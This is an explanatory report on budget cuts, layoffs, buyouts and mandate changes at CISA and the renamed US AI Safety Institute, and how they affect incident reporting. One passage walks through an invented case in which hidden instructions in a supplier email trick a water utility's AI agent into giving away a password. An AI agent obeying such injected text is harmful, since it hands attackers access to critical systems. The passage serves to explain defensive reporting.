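# Budget, staffing and mandate changes at US government security bodies since 2025, and what they mean for incident reporting

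## The two bodies, and what someone reporting an incident needs from them

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), is the US government's lead civilian body for computer security. Its work includes taking reports of cyberattacks from companies and public bodies, helping the victims and warning others who might be attacked next. The US AI Safety Institute was a far smaller unit that the Department of Commerce set up in 2023 to test advanced AI models. It still exists under another name. Both are executive-hosted bodies, meaning that they sit inside a government department and their leaders answer to the president or a member of the cabinet.

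CISA has lost roughly a third of its staff since early 2025 (Bhakta, 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*). The Commerce Secretary has also given the AI institute a new name and emphasis (Department of Commerce, 2025, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). The question is whether a body open to such changes can run a standing incident response function, which is a permanent service that receives reports, assesses them, coordinates the response and warns others.

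Such a service knows mostly what people choose to tell it. Jeff Greene, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said in an August 2024 CISA press release that "we can't help if we don't know about an incident". In its paperwork, CISA uses the word "reporter" for the company, researcher or public body that reports an incident.

### CISA's legal basis and its work in 2024

Congress created CISA in November 2018 through the *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018*, which renamed an existing part of DHS, the National Protection and Programs Directorate, and wrote its duties into law. CISA's director reports to the Secretary of Homeland Security and leads what the act calls "asset response". This covers giving technical help to organisations under attack, finding others with the same weakness, judging whether the damage could spread through a sector or region, coordinating with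 the investigators, and advising on how to use federal resources to recover faster. According to DHS's *Cyber Incident Response*, DHS leads in helping the victim and the Justice Department, through the FBI, leads the criminal investigation.

The response service rests on a section of *Domestic Security*, the title of the U.S. Code that covers DHS. The section places a national cybersecurity center within CISA, and the center "shall maintain" incident response teams. However, a later subsection leaves help to the director's "sole and unreviewable discretion", and helping one company gives no other company a right to the same. Congress has therefore required the teams to exist, but nobody who reports an incident can insist on a response. The section also doesn't set how many people the teams need or how fast they must come, so an agency with only a handful of responders would arguably comply.

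CISA's *2024 Year in Review* (2024) reports that the agency sent 2,131 warnings that year, up to November, to organisations in the early stages of a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. In fiscal year 2024 it also handled 845 cases in which someone had found a weakness in a product that the maker had to fix, and it put out almost 1,300 alerts, advisories and similar publications. In June 2024 it held the federal government's first rehearsal of a cyber incident involving AI, with more than 100 experts, and it held another in September. These are the agency's own counts of its activity, and they don't show how many attacks the warnings stopped. They do show that CISA had a working service, and they give a baseline for later years.

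Most private companies that reported incidents did so voluntarily. A 2022 law required CISA to write rules making reporting mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, but by the end of 2024 the agency had published only a proposal.

### The AI Safety Institute's thinner footing

In November 2023 the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards laboratory. The institute was to support work that President Biden had assigned to the department by executive order that same week. Congress then included $10 million to set up the institute in the appropriations for fiscal 2024, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. But no statute established the institute, defined its duties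 or required it to continue. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that without such a law, the department could change or eliminate the institute's scope by its own decision.

The gap was still open in June 2026, when FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* described the unit as lacking formal authorization from Congress. Later that month a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) recounted. A committee vote is an early stage; both chambers must pass a bill before the president can sign it. The unit now goes by the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the form that appears in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ("Super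 intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, however capable.)

At the end of 2024 the institute tested models. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, as NIST announced that August in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so the access depended on goodwill. One result was NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a joint evaluation with the institute's British counterpart. The American team tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. Specialists from CISA and the National Security Agency helped with this part, and OpenAI received the findings before it released the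 model.

The institute's founding tasks were to develop standards, methods of marking AI-generated content and testing environments. This work was useful, but unlike CISA's, it did not include taking calls from people whose systems had just failed.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably: information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is continuous and runs in every direction between developers, researchers and governments, so that they can learn from one another and prevent problems. An incident report is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority, typically from a company to a government body, that something has already happened. It is due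 within a set period. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it in real time, while those involved exchange information.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, only helps its members exchange warnings about weaknesses and threats. It has no part in compulsory reporting. A government can likewise require incident reports, and collect and count them, without being able to respond. The slides rightly warn against mistaking a reporting mandate for a capacity to respond, since collecting reports costs much less than responding to them. They also advise against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, presumably because a company that fears this will stop sharing.

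The definition of an AI incident is less settled. At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*. In the first, somebody attacks an AI system, for example by stealing the model or feeding it poisoned data. In the second, the AI does the harm through misuse or malfunction, for example by helping a criminal or encouraging a user's delusions. CISA's processes fit the first category fairly well, because an attack on an AI system is also an attack on a computer system.

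### One report, step by step

Suppose a small-town water utility uses an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks by itself, to read suppliers' emails and order parts. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the night engineer discovers that hidden instructions in an email have tricked the agent into giving away a password. A stranger has used it to log in to the system that runs the pumps. This case is invented, but the trick, called prompt injection, is a known one, and Raunak and Cihon list it among their examples of attacks on AI.

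The engineer can reach CISA by telephone or email at any hour, according to a July 2024 notice preserved in IFCPP's *Incident and Anomalous Activity Reporting* (2024). There is also an online form. The agency would like to know who the victim is, what happened, how the intruder got in, what the effects are and what the utility has done so far, along with technical traces such as network addresses and suspicious files. The engineer won't have all of this at two in the morning, and CISA's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting* advises sending what is clear at once and adding the rest later. This also eases a concern raised in the workshop slides that short deadlines leave no time for proper analysis.

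Next, an analyst assesses the report by deciding how urgent it is and whether it matches any others. Stolen passwords at four utilities in one week, all involving the same AI agent, are a campaign rather than four local problems. CISA's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* says the agency is revising its form partly because better questions should help staff rank incidents, track an attacker across victims and deal with those victims.

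If there is a pattern, someone must contact the other utilities that use the same agent. CISA has done this on a large scale with ransomware. As Cimpanu (2024) explained in *CISA sent 2,100+ pre-ransomware alerts this year*, private firms tell the agency about early signs of an attack, and the agency alerts the likely target before the criminals steal or lock its data. Sometimes CISA can see a vulnerable machine on the internet but doesn't know who owns it. If the machine is linked to critical infrastructure, the director may issue a subpoena to find out. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems, but in 2024 this power led CISA to more than 1,200 vulnerable devices that control things like power plants and water utilities.

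Meanwhile, our utility may want technical help to confirm that the intruder has gone and to get the pumps safely back under control. It has to ask CISA for this help, and CISA may decline. If CISA agrees, its team can include private specialists, provided the utility approves.

The warning to everyone else comes later and takes more care. CISA's *Sharing Cyber Event Information* says the agency may share what it has learned in anonymous form. If the AI agent has a flaw, CISA will normally work with the maker on a fix before publishing, since an early announcement would show other attackers the method. The follow-up may last for months, as the engineer finds and sends in more traces, analysts come back with questions, and the utility tries to learn whether the weakness that let the attacker in is permanently fixed.

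### What the utility has to be able to count on

Four needs follow from this sequence. The most obvious is someone who can answer the phone at any hour, judge the report, and wake somebody who can act on it. This requires a rota of experienced staff with some spare capacity.

The utility also needs its report to stay confidential for as long as the weakness it describes or the resulting liability lasts, which can easily be longer than a presidential term. The report names the utility and in effect describes how to break into its water system. Attackers would like to have it, and so might a regulator or a lawyer for angry customers. The U.S. Code requires the center to ensure that such information is "appropriately safeguarded" against unauthorized disclosure. But other agencies also use the form to collect reports under their own powers, and CISA acknowledges in the supporting statement that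 it does not control what they do with the information.

The third need is a known contact. The law directs the center to designate one for outside organisations "to the extent practicable". In an emergency people call someone they have dealt with before, and the follow-up goes much faster if that person remembers the case. When an official leaves, their memory of past cases goes with them, and their successor inherits the contacts but has to earn their trust again.

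The last thing someone reporting an incident needs is a recipient whose purpose won't change after the report is in. The utility told CISA about its mistake because CISA's job was to help. If the agency later took on the job of punishing careless utilities, or stopped working on water systems, the utility could not take its report back. An AI company takes the same risk when it lets a government unit examine an unreleased model on the understanding that the unit is there to find safety problems. Both are relying on promises from officials who may later leave their posts.

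There are good reasons to let elected officials change how a response service works. Voters elect a president partly to redirect the agencies, and a service beyond any elected official's control would be hard to correct if it performed badly. These reasons are much weaker when the change is to the terms on which people have already handed over information.

### What a new administration can change, and what needs Congress

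The president sends Congress a budget request each year, but funding changes only when Congress passes an appropriation, the law that provides the money for that year. An authorization only permits Congress to provide money, so the draft bill that FedScoop described could authorize $100 million a year for the AI center in fiscal 2027 to 2029 and Congress could still provide none of it. An administration cannot simply cancel money that Congress has already provided. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, it must ask Congress to agree, though it may withhold the money for up to 45 days of congressional session in the meantime. Even a delay or a low request can harm a service that has to plan its shifts, because managers tend to stop hiring when they expect a cut.

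Only some senior appointments at the two bodies need the Senate's consent. The president chooses CISA's director with that consent, and the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* section requires the candidate to have, among other things, at least five years' experience of getting government and private bodies to work together on security. The president can remove the director without a vote, as President Trump did in 2020 when he dismissed the first director, Christopher Krebs, after Krebs had publicly rejected claims of a stolen election. An acting director can then run the agency for a time without the Senate's consent. One level down, the president alone appoints the head of the Cybersecurity Division, under another section of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title. The Senate had no role in choosing the AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly,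 whom the Commerce Secretary named in the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

Layoffs don't require a vote either. In a formal reduction in force, an agency must rank its staff by factors such as length of service and normally give them 60 days' notice. Employees on probation are easier to dismiss. Cybersecurity specialists whom DHS hires under a special recruitment law are on probation for three years, so many of the newest specialists can have the least job protection. Contracts for the software, monitoring and outside analysts that a response service buys are easier still to cut, because standard terms let the government end most of them at its own convenience, as long as it pays for the work done.

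An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It cannot override a statute or create funding, and the next president can revoke it. The AI Safety Institute began with an executive order, and a Commerce Secretary could rename it and rewrite its tasks by announcement. CISA has more protection, because only Congress can repeal the 2018 act that established it. But the act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security move functions between the agency's divisions, without a vote in Congress, by certifying to Congress 60 days ahead that the move is necessary. The director's duties under the act also include any others that the Secretary may delegate.

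## Money: what was requested, what Congress provided and what was spent

Congress has more control over funding than over most other things an administration can change. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut CISA's funding by 17%, and Congress cut it by 9%. But the appropriation became law seven months into the fiscal year, when CISA already had fewer employees than the administration had asked to keep.

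### Reconciling the figures for the 2026 request

The administration published an outline of its request on 2 May 2025 and the details on 30 May. Press reports then gave different figures for the same proposed cut.

The administration asked for $2.378 billion in total funding for CISA in fiscal 2026, $495 million below the 2025 level, according to *Understanding the FY2026 DHS Budget Request* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Defense One's *2026 budget proposal would axe one-third of CISA workforce* also gave a fall from $2.38 billion to $1.96 billion, but those figures cover only operations, meaning salaries and running costs, and leave out the systems that CISA buys through a separate account. The two sets of figures are easy to confuse because $2.38 billion is both the operations budget before the cut and the proposed total for the whole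 agency after it. Defense One first gave the total cut as $420 million, the operations figure, and later corrected it to $495 million. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gave $420 million as the cut to the whole agency.

The staff figures also come in two kinds, positions and full-time equivalents (FTEs). A position is a job the budget funds, whether or not it has been filled. One FTE is 2,080 hours of work a year, or 40 hours a week for 52 weeks. Someone who starts halfway through the year fills one position but supplies only half an FTE, so the FTE count is normally lower. FTEs are the more useful measure for a response service because they show how many hours it can cover. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or 4.2 FTEs before allowing for leave.

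| CISA | Fiscal 2025 | 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total funding | $2.873bn | $2.378bn | −$495m (−17.2%) |
| Operations only | $2.38bn | $1.96bn | −$420m (−17.6%) |
| Positions | 3,732 | 2,649 | −1,083 (−29.0%) |
| FTEs | 3,292 | 2,324 | −968 (−29.4%) |

The Congressional Research Service puts CISA's 2025 staffing at 3,294 full-time equivalents (FTEs), which leaves the percentage unchanged. Staffing would have fallen faster than funding partly because much of CISA's budget goes to technology, and the administration wanted to spend more on some of it.

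Neither staff measure counts actual employees. CISA had 3,395 employees in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026), so more than 300 of its 3,732 positions were vacant. eSecurity Planet's *Trump's 2026 Budget Guts CISA* (2025) reports that 301 vacant positions would lose their funding. Cutting 1,083 positions would therefore mean fewer than 1,083 dismissals.

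### Which divisions were to lose most

The position counts below come from Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). The 2025 column adds up to 24 fewer positions than the agency's total.

| Division | Main work | 2025 | 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder engagement | Relations with companies and other governments | 200 | 53 | −74% |
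| Risk management | Analysing threats to whole sectors | 179 | 58 | −68% |
| Integrated operations | Regional staff and coordination | 827 | 500 | −40% |
| Mission support | Administration | 788 | 570 | −28% |
| Emergency communications | Keeping emergency services in contact | 104 | 80 | −23% |
| Cybersecurity | Defending networks, handling incidents | 1,267 | 1,063 | −16% |
| Infrastructure security | Physical protection | 343 | 325 | −5% |

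The cybersecurity division would have lost the most money, $216 million, but this was only 18% of its budget. Budget documents attributed most of its lost positions to vacancies and to people already leaving through a voluntary scheme. A water utility reporting an incident at night would probably still have reached an analyst.

An organisation reporting an incident might have had more trouble reaching someone it knew, because the two divisions with the most outside contacts, stakeholder engagement and integrated operations, stood to lose 474 positions between them. More than half of the integrated operations loss came from one programme, which inspected chemical plants for security and whose legal authority had expired in 2023. Regional operations would still have lost $36 million, about 27% of their budget.

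The administration also proposed to cut $30.8 million from assessments of weaknesses in organisations' systems and $14 million from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA and private firms plan defences together. A programme that monitors federal agencies' own networks would have gained $66 million, according to GovWin IQ's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2026 Budget Request Highlights*. The proposals generally shifted funding from helping outsiders to protecting the government itself.

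### The administration's reasons

The administration chose that direction and described it as returning CISA to its core mission, with federal networks first. It also objected to CISA's past work on false claims about elections, which the agency had flagged to social media companies. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem told a congressional hearing that CISA under President Biden had taken on "somewhat of the role of the ministry of truth" by deciding what counted as misinformation.

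However, election security accounted for only 14 of the positions (1.3%) and about $40 million of the money (8%) that CISA would have lost. For the rest, DHS argued that organisations could use free training materials in place of CISA's courses, that state and local governments could take over bombing prevention and school safety, and that CISA's work with outside partners should only support the federal departments that oversee particular sectors.

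Some of this is reasonable. Inspectors have little to do when their programme has no legal authority, although CISA and some members of Congress had been trying to revive the programme. The argument about outside partners seems weaker for incidents, because a department that oversees one sector cannot easily notice the same attack in others. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, told Noem that he doubted a smaller staff would help CISA protect anyone.

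### What Congress provided for 2026

House and Senate negotiators agreed on a figure in January 2026, but a dispute over immigration enforcement delayed the whole DHS bill, which became law on 30 April. It gave CISA $2.605 billion, $268 million (9.3%) less than in 2025 and $227 million more than the administration had requested. Congress made slightly more than half of the proposed cut.

The agreement also tried to control CISA's staffing. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reported that it set aside $20 million to fill "critical positions", split evenly among five programmes. These included threat hunting, vulnerability management and security advisers, all of which matter to somebody reporting an incident. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) listed further conditions.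 CISA was to keep at least ten regional offices and at least one cybersecurity adviser working solely for each state or territory, and to spend $39.6 million on election security, the amount the administration had proposed to eliminate. The agreement also provided that CISA "shall not reduce staffing in such a way that it lacks sufficient staff" for its legal duties.

These conditions have little legal force because they appear in the joint explanatory statement that accompanies the bill. Legally binding directions appear in the appropriations act itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). Agencies usually follow explanatory statements anyway, since the committees that write them also write the next year's budget, but a company that wanted CISA to hire more responders would have little basis to sue over one. The statement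 also calls for "sufficient" staff without setting a minimum number, so DHS could argue that almost any number was enough.

The act does require DHS's chief financial officer to send Congress a monthly report on spending and staffing, according to the explanatory statement published by the Senate Appropriations Committee. Congress can therefore find out within weeks that CISA is shrinking, but stopping the decline is harder.

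### Whether CISA spent the money

On 18 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026), the White House office that releases appropriated money to agencies, approved the release of CISA's operations funding under the new act. The approval made the money available but doesn't show that CISA spent it. The funding was for fiscal 2026 only, so the agency had about four and a half months to commit it.

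CISA is unlikely to have spent all of the salary money on salaries. Secretary Mullin, who succeeded Noem at DHS, said the 2026 budget could support up to 3,400 employees, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. At the end of March the agency had 2,285. It would have needed to hire more than 1,100 people in six months to reach the level Congress had funded, and Mullin suggested it might not need so many if private companies did more. CISA may have put some of the difference into contracts or equipment. A large appropriation is of limited use to someone reporting an incident if the agency has not filled the jobs.

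### The 2027 request and its progress in Congress

On 3 April 2026, while the 2026 bill was still stalled, the administration sent Congress its 2027 budget request, which proposed cutting CISA's funding by $707 million. Cybersecurity Dive described this as roughly 30% of CISA's budget, but the $2.4 billion it used as the base again covers only the operations account. The cut would be 25% of total 2025 funding.

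However, the $707 million counts only programme cuts. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) put the net reduction, after transfers and other adjustments, at about $360 million. AFCEA, a professional association for defence and security technology, put it at more than $385 million. A simple explanation for the gap is that the lower figure covers only operations, which would fall by $360 million. Procurement would also fall by $69 million and research would rise by $43 million, making a net cut of $386 million, or 13.4%, and a total request of $2.487 billion. SC Media's *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump's fiscal 2027 budget* suggested that such gaps might instead come from different points of comparison.

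All of these figures use the 2025 level as their baseline because Congress had not yet settled the 2026 budget. The request is only $118 million (4.5%) below the 2026 level Congress enacted four weeks later, and it is $109 million above the administration's request for the year before. Part of that increase is for weapons-of-mass-destruction research that CISA would take over from another DHS office, so funding for its existing work would rise by less.

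The administration proposed 2,865 positions and 2,528 FTEs for CISA, each about 23% below the 2025 level. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, reported that the request could mean 900 more layoffs. But CISA's workforce in March was already 580 below the proposed number of positions. If Congress approved the request in full, the agency could still hire, although people in the programmes marked for closure might lose their jobs. The request would make much of the earlier staff loss permanent by removing the funding for jobs that people had already left.

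The administration's reasons had hardly changed. Its budget office said the aim was to end "weaponization and waste" and refocus CISA on federal networks and critical infrastructure, according to SecurityWeek's *White House Seeks to Slash CISA Funding by $707 Million*. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that the detailed plans would shrink the national force of security advisers and cut training for infrastructure operators. Those cuts seem unlikely to help small water utilities, which are part of the critical infrastructure the administration says it wants to protect.

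Congress has not finished work on the request. The House committee began work on its DHS bill in June, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Labor, Health and Human Services* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its text until 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund, and the two chambers still had to agree on one version. CISA's managers began the fiscal year without knowing their budget for the second year running.

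### How a proposed cut works before any vote

Eleven months passed between the detailed 2026 request and the appropriation. In the meantime, managers at CISA had reason to hold off hiring, and candidates with other offers had little reason to accept a job there. DHS wrote in its budget documents that "CISA will maintain this reduction and will only backfill mission-critical positions". DHS had in effect announced a hiring freeze, with exceptions, before Congress voted on the anticipated cut.

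In April 2025 DHS offered existing staff early retirement or deferred resignation, which let them stop working but draw their pay until the end of the fiscal year. Noem also wrote to employees urging them to leave. After the May budget request, anyone who had turned down the offer risked losing their job anyway, without the months of pay. The people best able to leave were presumably those with skills that private firms wanted, including most good incident responders.

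The administration made some cuts without waiting for Congress. MeriTalk reported that the administration had already ended the 14 election security positions by the time it formally asked Congress to abolish them.

The budget request did not cause every departure. The government was offering deferred resignation across many agencies, and some people would have taken it whatever the budget said. Defense One noted that it was unclear whether the proposed staff numbers already allowed for those who had accepted. If they did, the request partly recorded a decline that was already under way. CISA's 2025 appropriation of $2.873 billion was still in force when people began leaving in large numbers, so Congress had not cut the money for their jobs.

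The Axios article *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* cites an anonymous industry source who said that staff cuts and doubts about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with. This is only one person's opinion, but it is consistent with the need for a known contact. Axios also reported that CISA's acting director was planning to hire more than 300 people, a possible reversal of the cuts.

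### The AI center's $10 million

The AI center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CISA's 2026 appropriation was about 260 times the AI center's budget. The center's funding is no higher than in fiscal 2024, although the number and abilities of the models it has to test have grown greatly since then.

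The comparison with Britain somewhat exaggerates the difference, because other US agencies also contribute to testing, as they did with OpenAI's o1. But the center still has to pay its own core staff, and $10 million covers fewer salaries when AI companies are competing for the same people.

The center also has no appropriations account of its own. Its money comes out of NIST's much larger research funding. Congress can specify an amount for the center, as it did in 2024, but the center has to compete with the rest of the laboratory. CISA has separate accounts for operations, procurement and research that anyone can follow from year to year, so outsiders can see a cut to CISA much more easily than a change in the center's share.

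OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding, and the draft bill in Congress would authorize ten times its present budget. Some people argue that closer ties to the White House could bring in money, though the center would then depend even more on the favour of one administration.

At its present size, the center could not easily add a response service to its testing. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, staffing one desk around the clock, at 4.2 full-time equivalents (FTEs), would cost more than $1 million a year, or a tenth of the center's budget. A second analyst, a secure reporting system and staff to go and help would cost extra.

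## CISA's staff and leadership: how a third of the workforce left

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,285 at the end of March 2026, a fall of 31%. Most of those who left did so in the first five months of 2025, before Congress had voted on any cut. The largest group accepted offers from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to resign or retire early. Others lost their jobs or received orders to move to another agency, sometimes on the other side of the country.

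### Headcounts by date

| Date | CISA employees |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | 3,395 |
| January 2025 | about 3,300 |
| End of May 2025 | about 2,200 or about 2,500 |
| Before the DHS funding lapse of early 2026 | 2,389 |
| End of March 2026 | 2,285 |
| June 2026 | about 2,200 |

The January 2025 figure and the count of 2,389 come from MeriTalk. The June 2026 figure comes from testimony by Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, reported in Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure*.

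Estimates of CISA's headcount in May 2025 differ by about 300 people. One CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency was "down to around 2,200". But Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* reported that 176 people made up 7% of the workforce at the end of that month, which implies about 2,500, and CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* (2026) also gave around 2,500. The difference may be people who had agreed to resign and stopped working but stayed on the payroll until the end of September. None of these figures includes contractors, many of whom also stopped working for CISA.

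### February 2025: dismissing the newest staff

The Trump administration began its cuts with employees on probation, who are the easiest to dismiss. In February 2025 it fired more than 130 of them at CISA as part of a government-wide mass firing, according to CBS News' *Fired CISA probationary employees to be reinstated after U.S. judge's order*. All had been hired or promoted within the previous three years.

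CISA had many probationary employees because it was a young agency and had recently been hiring. Several of the staff it lost had joined through a programme that offered higher salaries to attract specialists from private firms, as Nextgov/FCW's *CISA works to contact probationary employees for reinstatement after court order* (2025) explained. The White House does not seem to have intended layoffs everywhere. In March, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, urged agencies to keep their cybersecurity teams because of the teams' role in national security.

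On 13 March Judge James Bredar, in Maryland, ordered the administration to reinstate probationary employees it had fired en masse, though he did not stop it from dismissing them later through a formal reduction in force. CISA posted a notice on its homepage asking anyone who thought the order covered them to get in touch. It reinstated those employees from 17 March but put them on paid leave, so they could not help anyone reporting an incident. The order was temporary, and in April an appeals court suspended the one that replaced it.

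### Spring 2025: buyouts and the plan to remove 1,300 people

Far more people left by accepting one of two offers from DHS. About 174 CISA employees had accepted the first, deferred resignation, by 28 March, according to Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025). In April DHS widened the terms to include early retirement and, for some jobs, a lump sum of up to $25,000. About 600 people accepted the second offer, and their last day was 30 May. Two people familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that the number was closer to 700.

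Axios later put the total at 774. This equals the earlier estimates of 174 and 600 combined, so it is probably not a separate count. A former official told Axios that the rest of the roughly 1,000 people who had left by then were likely on government contracts or in teams that the administration had closed.

Staff had about a week to decide on the April offer. During that week, on 10 April, Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025) reported in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* that the agency wanted to remove some 1,300 people by cutting about half of its full-time staff and 40% of its contractors. These numbers don't fit together well, since half of 3,300 employees is 1,650 before counting any contractors. Officials also said they were still deciding who would go and that the plan could change.

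So many people took the buyouts that CISA considered dropping its plans for mass layoffs, a former official told Axios. The departures were legally voluntary, which left little for a court to reverse, but staff agreed to leave under the threat of being laid off on worse terms.

Buyouts also gave managers less control over whom they lost than a reduction in force would have, in which the agency decides which units to shrink. Employees decide whether to accept an open offer, and early retirement is available only to those with long service.

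### Transfers to immigration enforcement and other agencies

Later in 2025 DHS began ordering CISA employees into jobs elsewhere in the department. Cybersecurity Dive reported in October that the orders, called management directed reassignments, had been going out for several months. DHS reassigned people to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, Customs and Border Protection, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Federal Protective Service, which guards government buildings. Employees had seven days to respond, and the government could fire anyone who refused.

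Many of the new jobs were far away. Officials who spoke anonymously said that DHS moved one person from Georgia to New York and another from New York to Texas, and that an employee ordered to Alaska quit. One official believed the aim was to make people resign so that DHS would not have to fire them. DHS told Bloomberg that it "routinely aligns personnel to meet mission priorities" and would pay for moves of more than 50 miles.

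The department is right that it may move staff to where it thinks they are most useful, but some of the transfers are hard to explain that way. One employee who worked on ransomware was ordered to become a FEMA supervisor in another state or resign, and an official attributed this to his association with Jen Easterly, CISA's director under President Biden. If that account is right, the order had nothing to do with the agency's priorities, which included ransomware response. CISA's chief meteorologist, who worked on protecting infrastructure from extreme weather, went to the Federal Protective Service.

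DHS also shifted nearly $144 million of CISA's surplus budget to Immigration and Customs Enforcement before Congress passed a large increase in immigration funding in July 2025, according to a senator's estimate reported in Axios' *Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0* (2025).

### The October 2025 layoffs

On 10 October 2025, ten days into a government shutdown, White House budget director Russell Vought announced layoffs across the federal government. MeriTalk noted that no earlier shutdown had led to permanent job cuts. Government Executive's *Multiple CISA divisions targeted in shutdown layoffs, people familiar say* (2025) listed the stakeholder engagement and infrastructure security divisions among those affected. Officials told Cybersecurity Dive that the layoffs also affected integrated operations, the division that runs CISA's round-the-clock watch center, but not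 the cybersecurity division.

CISA laid off far fewer people than took buyouts, but the exact number is uncertain. Many reports gave 176, which was the total for all of DHS. In a court filing, Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, counted 54 layoff notices, all in the stakeholder engagement division. He appears to have left out the other divisions, so the true figure is probably between 54 and 176.

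A court order did not protect the 54. After unions sued, Judge Susan Illston, in California, blocked layoffs made since the shutdown began, but only in "competitive areas" that contained members of the unions in the case. These are the groups into which an agency must sort its employees before a reduction in force, so protection depended on who else was in an employee's group, regardless of how important the work was. According to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS says shutdown layoffs at CISA will proceed despite court injunction* (2025), CISA argued that none of the 54 worked in such a group and that it had planned the layoffs beforehand.

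In November, Congress passed the spending law that ended the shutdown, which also reversed layoffs made during it and barred new ones until 30 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Department Layoff Notices Can Remain in Effect, Judge Says*. By its wording, the law covered the 54 people laid off at CISA. In December, Illston ordered five other agencies to restore their staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Paused Again by California Judge*. DHS was not among them, either because it had already complied or because the case did not cover its employees, and it is unclear whether the 54 returned to work. Neither the law nor Illston's order dealt with transfers or buyouts, through which CISA had lost many more people.

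### Which functions lost the most

CISA has not published departures by division, so the best figures come from employees who spoke anonymously to Cybersecurity Dive in June 2025. They said the cybersecurity division shrank from around 1,100 people to between 800 and 850, a loss of about a quarter, although one employee put the loss at closer to 200. The administration's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the division by 16%, so the division may already have shrunk more than the administration wanted.

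The number of cybersecurity advisers fell 41%, from about 164 to about 97, or from an average of about three per state to about two. These field staff connect companies with federal help, and an adviser may be the only person from CISA that anyone at a small water utility has met. In May 2025, at least half of CISA's regional offices and nearly all of its operational divisions were about to be without a permanent leader, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top CISA division chiefs depart amid broader agency reduction plans* (2025).

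The 54 layoff notices in stakeholder engagement equal 27% of that division's 200 budgeted positions for 2025, and they came after the buyouts.

Some of the people who left had been closely identified with a particular service. Matt Hartman, the second most senior official in the cybersecurity division, left in May 2025, and Lisa Einstein, the chief AI officer, had resigned in February. David Stern, whom Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, calls the driving force behind a key ransomware notification scheme, has also gone. The departures continued in 2026 with the agency's chief information officer, its head of human resources and a leader of the cybersecurity division, according to McKay (2026), in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*

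### The end of the election security team

Election security is the one area where the administration set out to end the work. In February 2025 CISA put 17 election security employees on leave and started an internal review of their work. Those affected included the regional election security advisers. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that supports such work, describes the advisers as former state and local officials who gave election offices on-site help.

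DHS later moved the team to other agencies. A former official told Cybersecurity Dive that, as far as they knew, everyone in the core group on leave had been reassigned. CISA also stopped supporting a center through which election offices shared warnings. In July 2025, two Democrats in Congress, Representative Joseph Morelle and Senator Alex Padilla, were still trying to find out which division was responsible for election security and what had happened to the review (Morelle and Padilla, 2025).

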